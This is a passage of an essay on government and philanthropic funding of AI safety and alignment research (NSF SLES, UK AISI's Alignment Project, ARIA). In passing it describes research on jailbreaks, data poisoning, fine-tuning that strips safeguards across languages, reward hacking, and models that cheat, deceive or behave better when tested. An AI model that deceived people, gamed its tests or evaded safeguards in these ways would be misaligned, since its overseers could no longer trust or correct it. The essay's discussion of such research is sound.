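| Generative models | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar or noisy data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learning what people want from a system | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Effects of automated decisions on people | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Some projects fit more than one row, so a difference of one project means little. Even so, the second round was clearly more varied, since control accounted for about three-quarters of the awards in 2023 and less than half in 2024.

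The project on unfamiliar data received $800,000 (Adams, 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*). It studies networks that learn from connected records, such as payments between bank accounts. Some past frauds will be mislabeled, and criminals change their methods once a detector works. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) defines safety as performance that holds up under these two hazards. A banker would call that accuracy under difficult conditions, so the project came about as close as any that NSF funded to the kind of work the agency had tried to exclude.

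Only one project resembles fairness research. Zhang (2025), in *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, starts from the fact that people react to the systems that judge them. In Colombia, applicants for welfare manipulated their data to qualify. If Pₜ is the population at time t and fₜ is the model making decisions about it, the next population depends on both:

Pₜ₊₁ ∼ Tₜ(Pₜ, fₜ)

T describes how people respond. A rule that looks safe now may therefore produce a worse population of cases later. Zhang uses "long-term safety" to mean safety over many rounds of this feedback. Alignment researchers usually use the phrase to mean the safety of AI systems much more capable than today's, and a programme officer who searched a list of titles for it would have found both kinds of work.

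### Two projects on what people want

Daniel Brown of the University of Utah centred his grant on the alignment problem. In *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025), he introduces it as the question of how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. He aims to bound the errors of a system that learns its goal from human feedback, design short tests of whether a system's goal matches a person's, and make systems act cautiously while they are still unsure.

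His group's work on robots that learn from demonstrations shows how a project on alignment could satisfy NSF's demand for guarantees. After watching some demonstrations D, the robot does not settle on one guess about what the person wants. It assigns a probability to each candidate goal R. For any plan π, it can then work out how much the plan would lose if R were the true goal:

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

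V*(R) is the best score anyone could achieve under R, and V(π, R) is the score the plan would get. The robot looks for the smallest number ε such that P(loss ≤ ε | D) is at least, say, 95%. If ε is too large, the robot asks for another demonstration. For example, two demonstrations of laying a table may not show whether the position of the glasses matters, so ε will be large. After eight, ε may be small enough for the robot to stop asking.

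The guarantee holds only if the person's real goal is among the candidates and the person makes the kinds of mistakes the robot expects. Both assumptions are reasonable for laying a table. For a very capable system with a broad task, finding the right set of candidates is most of the difficulty. Still, this is alignment research, and Brown was doing it before NSF asked for it. In 2021 he published work on how to verify value alignment.

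The other project, led by Sandhya Saisubramanian at Oregon State, is about unwritten rules. A self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones has obeyed its instructions but broken a rule that no designer thought to write down. *No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating such norms in deontic logic, which deals with what an agent ought to do and may do, and then training systems to respect them. It also proposes generating norms that would surprise the engineer, to find the ones the engineer forgot.

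Their early results are more practical. One method learns a user's preferences from comparisons and spoken or written explanations, and chooses questions that are easy to answer. Another decides when a robot should interrupt someone for advice. A third learned people's route preferences well enough for a robot to navigate two kilometres of city without a detailed map.

Houssam Abbas, a member of this team, had a background in verifying cyber-physical systems. He has since given a talk, advertised by Oregon State University's *Normative AI*, that included a tutorial on alignment and its pitfalls. Supporters of public funding hope it will draw researchers from other fields into alignment. But Abbas is only one researcher, and his interest in machine ethics may well predate his grant.

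### Did the winners relabel their work?

The clearest sign that applicants borrowed NSF's vocabulary is the abstract of a joint Cornell and Georgia Tech project, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025, CPS-VO). Whole sentences in the abstract match the funding call with only a few words changed. The project uses control theory, formal methods and the study of groups of autonomous machines, all of which the investigators already specialised in. They plan to test their methods on robotic cars in a scale model of a city.

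Applicants normally copy the language of a call, so the wording proves little about their research. Stronger evidence is that NSF was already paying for similar projects under other names. Grantome, a website that republishes grant abstracts, has one from NSF's 2016 series for robots that learn with probabilistic guarantees of following a specification. In another, from 2018, researchers promised robots that imitate people with provable safety. In April 2023, before anyone had won an SLES grant, NSF's cyber-physical systems programme started paying for the work in CPS-VO's *Formal Methods for Safe, Efficient, and Transferable Learning-enabled Autonomy*. An outsider could not easily tell any of these projects from the control projects in SLES.

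Most of the control researchers did not have to relabel their work, because they had called it safety for years and it fit NSF's definition. Much of the money probably paid for more of what NSF already supported, which is a problem for anyone who hoped it would expand alignment research.

The language model project is a mixed case. *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (Zhao, 2025) describes a method for finding where a model stores a skill. The researchers subtract a model's original parameters from its parameters after extra training, then search for the smallest part of the difference that preserves the new skill. Between 1% and 10% of the parameters were enough. The paper came out in 2024, and the second-round grants with known dates began that October, so most of the research must have been done before the grant began.

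A later paper used the method on safety training. Training a model on harmful examples in one language also breaks its safeguards in others, because the languages share the parameters responsible. The researchers copied the damaged part into an untouched model and broke its safeguards in languages they had never attacked. NSF had invited this kind of inspection of a model's internals. The paper is research on attacks, but it is also useful to alignment researchers because it shows how shallow safety training can be.

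### The 2025 workshop

About 80 people met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025 to hear the grantees and discuss what to study next. According to the resulting report, *Science of Safe AI*, most SLES investigators come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The organisers wanted other points of view, so they invited people who work on machine learning theory and on making language models more factual and logical.

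This widened the group, but only within universities. Apart from government staff and two people from IBM and the research company Galois, nearly every listed participant was an academic. Nobody came from a leading AI company or an alignment nonprofit. According to the report, AI safety needs ideas from four research communities: human-AI interaction, learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. Alignment researchers appear only in the bibliography, where roughly five of the 16 entries have authors the field would recognise, and most of those entries are about attacks on language models.

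Participants could not agree on one definition of safety. They grouped their answers under the state of the system (for example, a drone not hitting the ceiling), its resistance to adversaries, and its effect on the people around it. Several pointed out that harm depends on context, since a robot that spills water does less damage in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs care. A few gave more abstract answers, such as "avoiding catastrophic failures".

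One working group was devoted to adversaries, a topic NSF had excluded from the call. Its members discussed jailbreaks, poisoned training data and agents that use tools, and recommended research on circuits inside language models as a possible defence. Systems that competently pursue the wrong objective got hardly any attention. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, Lindemann (2025) did ask how to stop teams of robots from hacking their rewards, but this was one task in a project about formal specifications for fleets of drones and cars.

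The report also gives the safety of autonomous control systems and robots as the catalyst for SLES. But NSF's call had opened with AI systems that were growing in size and gaining new capabilities, and Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Two years later, the grantees remembered the programme as a response to the problem they worked on. This could influence what the next set of reviewers considers central, even if nobody intended it to.

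### What came afterwards

NSF had planned only two rounds, and the last deadline was in January 2024. The programme's page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now in NSF's archive and lists no successor. The workshop's participants had asked for a new programme that would bring their four communities together. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with NSF as a partner.

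Control researchers could return to the programmes that had supported them before. The grant described in CPS-VO's *Provable Enforcement of Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers for Safety-Critical CPS* went to Berkeley and began in January 2026. Open Philanthropy was giving money directly to professors. In September 2025, TDAI (2025), a research institute at Ohio State, announced two Open Philanthropy grants to Huan Sun, a professor there. In October, UMIACS announced another award, for research at Maryland on how language models behave when they work together (*Zhang Receives Award from Open Philanthropy to Enhance Safety in Generative-AI Agents*, 2025). Both professors could have applied to SLES, but with direct grants the funder chose the projects.

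Many SLES grants run until 2027, and most students who started on them in 2024 will finish around 2029. Some of these students may still move to alignment research, so any verdict on the programme is provisional.

### How the forecast did

The critics were right about who would get the money. Of the 20 known projects, 12 are about control, and only Brown's and Saisubramanian's are mainly about getting a system to adopt the goals people intend. John Wentworth had predicted that a large influx of public money would leave more than 90% of the field working on alignment in name only. SLES was far too small to have that effect on the whole field, but 18 of its 20 known projects are mainly about something other than alignment.

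They were less right about the reasons. Larks expected academics to relabel their existing work as safety, but the control researchers were already doing safety research by a definition older than the alignment field. SLES hardly drifted towards fairness, although NSF had mentioned criminal justice. There is also no sign so far that SLES drew anyone away from alignment. Brown was already working on it and used his grant to continue.

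The reason for this result is less clear. Perhaps few alignment researchers applied, because private grants were quicker, or perhaps they applied and reviewers preferred better-specified projects about robots. Open Philanthropy's staff could read the proposals and the reviews, so they are among the few people who could know. The answer matters for future programmes, because a funder can fix the first problem by recruiting applicants and the second by choosing other reviewers.

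The results give a rough test of whether the partnership was worthwhile for Open Philanthropy, which provided a quarter of the planned budget. If it cared only about alignment, and NSF would otherwise have spent its own share on unrelated work, the partnership was better than direct grants only if more than a quarter of the money went to alignment. Treating all projects as equal in size, a strict count puts alignment's share at 2 in 20, or 10%. A generous count, which adds all three projects on generative models, gives exactly 25%, so Open Philanthropy would only have broken even. The 10% figure may be too high, because Brown's award was only $439,425, less than half the first-round average. The calculation leaves out prestige and contacts with new fields, which Open Philanthropy may have valued, and it gives no credit for more reliable robots, though they have some value.

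### A call in 2016 without a partner

If NSF had written a safety call after the federal plan of October 2016, it would probably have used staff from the same divisions, working without anyone from the alignment field. They might well have quoted the plan's two sentences on value alignment in the introduction. The rest of the call would most likely have asked for work on verified robots, safe reinforcement learning and trustworthy machines, since NSF was already funding these subjects. Without a partner that wanted to avoid duplication, they would have had less reason to exclude adversarial examples, which were about to become one of the most popular subjects in machine learning.

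An earlier call could hardly have included the phrases that let alignment into SLES, because the research behind them was too recent. Chris Olah's circuits work came in 2020, and research on competent systems with the wrong goals took shape a year or so later. A program officer who followed the field closely could have used *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It set out five problems: side effects, reward hacking, oversight of systems that get little human feedback, safe exploration and unfamiliar data. Control researchers could have started on the last two immediately, and a call based on the whole list would have attracted them in large numbers unless NSF had reserved money for the other three.

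If a programme of $10 million a year had done as well as SLES did on the strict count, a tenth of its money, or $1 million a year, would have gone to alignment research. That would have paid for about ten doctoral students, a real addition to so small a field. The other $9 million would have exceeded the alignment field's whole budget, but most of it would have gone to people who published at control and robotics conferences, applied to their own panels and had little to do with alignment researchers. They could have changed what officials meant by "AI safety" long before they affected the work at MIRI or DeepMind.

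## What happened when a government named alignment itself

NSF's SLES call combined alignment with several related subjects, and most of the money went to the other subjects. On 30 July 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a narrower fund, the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million. AISI already employed alignment researchers, and they wrote the call. The project's results help show how much of the SLES outcome was due to public funding itself, and how much to the wording of NSF's call and its choice of reviewers.

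### Two questions and eleven subjects

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave two priority questions. The first was how to prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security even when they are trying to, which researchers call AI control. The second was how to design systems that don't try in the first place, which researchers call alignment. A computing environment that a hostile model can't escape would help with control, and a training method that never produces a hostile model would solve alignment. A proof that a drone will stay away from the ceiling does neither, so the two questions alone ruled out most of what SLES funded.

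The accompanying agenda, *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, lists eleven areas, roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most experimental. It starts with information theory and cryptography, followed by economics, learning theory and cognitive science, and ends with control. AISI's staff chose areas they thought the safety community "currently underrates", according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*.

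One early reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and the sum not very large. But £15 million was about $20 million, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at only about $12 million. (That is a much narrower count than the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and training in 2024.)

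UK AISI's agenda described alignment problems in the language of other disciplines. For economists, UK AISI described alignment as a game between a person and an AI system that may have abilities the person doesn't anticipate. An employer has a similar problem when she writes a contract for a worker whose skills she cannot list. UK AISI also asked what to reward when announcing a forecast changes the outcome. For example, a system rewarded for accurate predictions could announce that a bank is about to fail, start a run on it, and be rewarded when the bank fails.

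This approach fits Kyle Myers's finding that a familiar subject attracts applicants far more than money does. AISI could restate the alignment problem so that it looked familiar to economists but was still about alignment. But this would also make it easier for them to submit an ordinary economics paper with an AI system in place of the worker.

Many of the agenda's alignment questions concerned debate and related ways to supervise very capable systems, because AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its alignment team had worked on those. The staff acknowledged the imbalance and said it didn't reflect their priorities. A fund run by a few insiders could favour their own ideas. This differs from the usual worry about public funding, which is that outsiders will take over the field's standards.

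### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants began with a short form that allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for the planned results and 200 for the budget. AISI scored the forms on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI's network of experts. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the full proposals.

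The sponsors were AISI's main protection against relabelling. A roboticist who added the word "alignment" to an old proposal would have had to spend a month explaining to a specialist how the project would help with a system that is trying to do harm. Some applicants would give up. Others might change the project, which is what supporters of public funding want a grant to achieve.

Sponsorship takes a lot of expert time. If each applicant needed one day a week, the 101 shortlisted applicants took up about 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's work.

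According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 won funding. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with 12% in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. The winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Decisions on the shortlist were due in November 2025, and AISI announced the winners in February 2026, less than seven months after the call opened.

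By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* indicates that all of it went to these projects. If so, the average grant was about £450,000, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects. As in 2015, the first backers seem to have had more fundable proposals than they could afford.

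OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, to support ideas that researchers could pursue outside the leading companies, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business had been partners from the start. Open Philanthropy had no vote on SLES proposals, but UK AISI let each partner score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore, in principle, mark down a project that might embarrass it. OpenAI's involvement became public only when AISI announced the winners, so it may have had no part in choosing them.

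### What the money bought

Descriptions of ten of the 60 projects give a partial picture of the portfolio. AISI picked three of them to illustrate the portfolio's range. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, which each received 165,000 Canadian dollars for a year. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes one by economists in Toulouse and at Northwestern University.

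| Project leaders | Field | Subject | Connection to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Van Roy | Mathematical modelling | How training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk | Direct |
| John Duchi | Statistics | The data a system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Direct |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Whether further training can correct cheating and deception | Direct |
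| Zhijing Jin | Game theory | Guarantees against misaligned behaviour among groups of AI agents | Direct |
| LawZero | Machine learning | An AI system that checks claims and has few goals of its own | Direct |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economics | Incentives, information and memory for AI systems in use | Partial |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Economics | Misalignment, robustness and trust between people and AI | Partial |
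| Bei Jiang | Statistics | How to estimate the chance of very rare failures | Partial |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics and optimisation | More predictable training | Indirect |
| Yonatan Kahn | Physics | Simulated particle data for studying how models learn | Weak |

Five of these ten projects are directly about alignment, compared with two of the 20 known SLES projects. The ten aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the true share among all 60 could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths. But none of the ten is about robots, vehicles or power systems, the subjects of most SLES projects.

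Kong's project is an example of a direct connection. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong is a fellow, explains that a model built for one purpose may learn to cheat at its tasks or drift from that purpose without its users noticing. Kong wants to know whether a small amount of corrective training, applied while the model is in use, reliably fixes this. A negative answer would also be useful, because companies already rely on such training and would learn that they need something stronger.

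LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a different kind of system, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. UK AISI also lists Bengio among the advisers who guide the fund's direction. A separate panel judged the proposals, but such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with few experts.

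Jiang's work on rare failures would help alignment researchers and many other people. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in ten million conversations, the tester needs 30 million clean ones. Statisticians can often do better by testing dangerous inputs more often than they occur and then correcting for it:

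failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Fᵢ is 1 if the model fails on input xᵢ and 0 otherwise, P is how often the input occurs in real use, and Q is how often the tester chose it. An input chosen a thousand times more often in testing than it occurs in real use counts for a thousandth as much. The method works well for jailbreaks, where testers have some idea which inputs are dangerous. It works less well for a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them, because its failures in testing then differ from its failures in use.

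Silverstein and Ganguli study the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Many different parameter settings fit the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Their optimiser should reach each kind of solution with a known probability. If it does, researchers might be able to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complicated, aligned ones. But the team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Companies would want those improvements even if the project never gave researchers control over a model's goals, so the project carries some of the risk Luke Muehlhauser warned about.

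Kahn's project is further from alignment. Physicists can simulate particle collisions and know exactly which quantities produced the data, so they can check whether a model has discovered those quantities or only learned to imitate the results. This could improve the theory of how models learn and why larger ones do better. The project counts as research on AI systems that threaten collective security only under a generous reading, and its funding suggests that even specialists who work closely with applicants will support some speculative projects with little direct connection to alignment.

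AISI invited people who had never considered alignment, and it attracted some eminent economists. Bergemann and Morris, known for their work on how rules and information shape behaviour, are now applying that work to AI. Although this is close to their earlier research, they are trying to answer a different question, so it is more than relabelling. Others were already in the field. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Ganguli among the recipients of $16.6 million in private alignment grants, made more than three years before AISI's call.

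### One director's thesis

Britain had already started a larger programme through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is modelled partly on DARPA and gives individual directors money to pursue an idea. One director, the software engineer David Dalrymple ("davidad"), used £59 million to start Safeguarded AI in 2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

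For an electricity grid, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They state what counts as safe, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout.
3. An AI system designs a controller and supplies a certificate, which is a mathematical argument that the controller stays within the limit.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the engineers use the controller only if it passes.

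A certificate can be much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone finds a function V that is lowest when the grid is running normally, and shows that under the new controller

V(next state) < V(current state)

whenever the grid is disturbed. Under suitable mathematical conditions, the grid then settles back to normal, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found V, so the method could in theory get useful work out of a misaligned one. But everything depends on the model and the definition of safety, and for broad tasks those are as hard to write as the goal itself.

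The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple had set aside £18 million for a team to train AI systems for this process, and applications were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled telling colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, because he now expected companies to develop the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's technology chief asked what would happen if they stopped immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but quickly agreed, as did the chief executive. The £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

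ARIA then cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director.

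In her new thesis, from May 2026, she gives up on a timely international agreement about gatekeepers. AI can now write software much faster than people can check it, so the programme will help people verify that software and make society more resilient. ARIA has also moved the programme from the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles.

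Few of the projects ARIA has funded are about alignment in the narrow sense. Most of the theory projects in ARIA's *Funded projects* are in formal verification, probability or category theory (a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together). Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, probably the closest to traditional alignment research, has closed. The team on one applied project interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how drugs reach patients. That work could prevent shortages, but it has little to do with the goals of AI systems.

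Someone worried about dilution could reasonably cite this history, because a programme that started as a plan for containing very powerful AI now mostly pays for reliable software. But unlike in the cases critics usually have in mind, the programme changed because its director changed his forecast, not because applicants pulled it away from its purpose. ARIA let him act on the new forecast within days, so he didn't spend three years on a plan he no longer believed in.

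That speed also depends on the director being right. If companies' systems are worse at this work than Dalrymple expected, ARIA will not have trained the alternative. Ammann acknowledges that the programme can only get as much help from AI as the systems' alignment and reliability allow, and says her team will keep checking whether current alignment methods continue to work. The programme now relies on other people's alignment research at least as much as it contributes to it.

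### Whether a government could have hired these people in 2016

AISI and ARIA could run these programmes because they employed people who had already learned the subject in a field that companies and private donors paid for. Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Ammann had spent nearly a decade working on AI risk by 2026, so in 2016 she had barely started. Dalrymple had spent about five years developing his ideas.

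Much of the literature also did not exist in 2016. The reading that UK AISI suggests to economists interested in debate starts with Irving's own 2018 paper, and the earliest work that UK AISI gives as an example of research on forecasts that alter events is from 2017. A programme officer in 2016 would have had *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the four topics that Nick Bostrom sent to the White House, and MIRI's papers on ideal reasoners. Those were enough for a decent call for proposals, but not for one covering eleven areas with questions tailored to each discipline.

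A smaller programme would have needed fewer people, though. Suppose a call in 2016 had drawn 300 applications, as the Future of Life Institute's did, and had shortlisted 38, the same share as AISI. Sponsoring each applicant for one day a week over four weeks would have taken about 150 days in total, or ten weeks' work for three people. Borrowing them would have been a real but brief sacrifice for so small a field.

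The US government had ways to employ such people. NSF regularly borrows academics from their universities for a year or two, and DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time. Stuart Russell's students were too junior, and Russell had just opened CHAI, but a government needed only one or two willing people with enough standing to choose the reviewers.

Officials would also have had to want to hire technical staff. UK AISI recruited after ChatGPT, when the prime minister was interested in the subject and Bengio and other famous researchers had begun to warn about it. It has hired more than 100 technical staff under what it describes as a "unique structure" that lets it operate like a startup. It is hard to imagine the US government creating that structure in 2016 for a problem the White House had just decided to leave for later.

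A programme of this kind was more realistic in 2020. By then, researchers had published work on debate, circuits and learning from human preferences, and more of them had several years' experience. Political interest was still weak, but one agency head could have approved a $10 million programme without persuading a whole government.

Good public funding before 2023 depended partly on earlier private funding, because donors and companies had to support people long enough for them to become experts a government could hire. This weakens the case for a large programme in 2016. It also makes private and public money look less like alternatives, since the private money of the late 2010s made the public programme of 2025 possible.

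### Keeping the specialists

A government that depends on a few experts can also lose them. In June 2026 members of AISI's alignment team and of Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, started Resolution, a research organisation in Berkeley. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names Irving and two of AISI's alignment researchers, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among the seven founders, and says more of the team will join. The organisation hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

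Irving leads its research, and the directors of its research areas report to him. His title in the launch post was still AISI's chief scientist, and it is unclear from that post and the later funding announcement whether he will keep any role in government.

Coefficient Giving committed its record $160 million to Resolution, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The certain part alone is about three times the £27 million that AISI and its partners raised for 60 projects, and Resolution promises salaries well above those of universities and most nonprofits.

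In February 2026 UK AISI said that a second round of the fund would open in the summer, and in March its *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect it. By August UK AISI had replaced that guidance with a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI hasn't given a reason. The departures are an obvious possible explanation, since Resolution recruited from the team that wrote the agenda and worked with applicants. But AISI may also have run out of money, or may have wanted to see results from the first 60 projects before choosing more. The existing grants continue, and AISI still has a large technical staff.

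The move isn't clearly a loss for alignment research as a whole. The same people will work on the same problem with more money, and Resolution plans to pass some of its grant on to others. Its founders have a good argument for working together, since they think ideas from learning theory and debate can fill each other's gaps, but only if the researchers talk often. AISI may also deserve some credit for bringing together a team that a donor was willing to back on this scale.

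Universities and newcomers bear the loss. AISI's staff spent weeks helping outsiders apply their skills to alignment. Resolution wants experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are already scarce, that hiring them may worsen the shortage, and that younger researchers could suffer.

This complicates the argument for a second source of money, which depends on public and private funders failing independently. If a private donor can hire away the people who make a public programme work, the programme may get worse as the donor expands. The government can protect the programme's budget more easily than the quality of its decisions, because it can commit money for three years but can't stop staff from resigning.

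### American money after the Action Plan

The US AI Action Plan, by contrast, recommended a DARPA programme on interpretability and control but attached no budget to it. It is still unclear how much alignment or interpretability research federal agencies have funded as a result. The 2016 plan is a reason for caution, since it also named the right subjects, but NSF took more than six years to issue a call for safety research proposals.

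In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee that total federal research spending would fall in 2027. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that he also promised $5 billion for the use of AI in science, drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies. That is nearly 140 times the Alignment Project's total, but it is meant for making discoveries with AI, and he did not mention safety among its purposes. Alignment researchers who want some of it will have an incentive to present their work as a way to speed up science.

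Committee members asked Kratsios about almost $1 billion in NSF grants that the agency had held up. He said he didn't know the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals win. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defended the change as a way to fund bolder ideas and said NSF would still award grants on merit.

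Peer review has its faults, and ARIA roughly does give one knowledgeable person more power. But it chose Dalrymple and Ammann because they knew the subject. An appointee chosen for political loyalty would have the same freedom without the knowledge, and could end a programme as quickly as Dalrymple ended his £18 million competition. A researcher deciding in 2026 whether to build a five-year alignment project on federal money would have to allow for that risk, even if the agency had written the call well.
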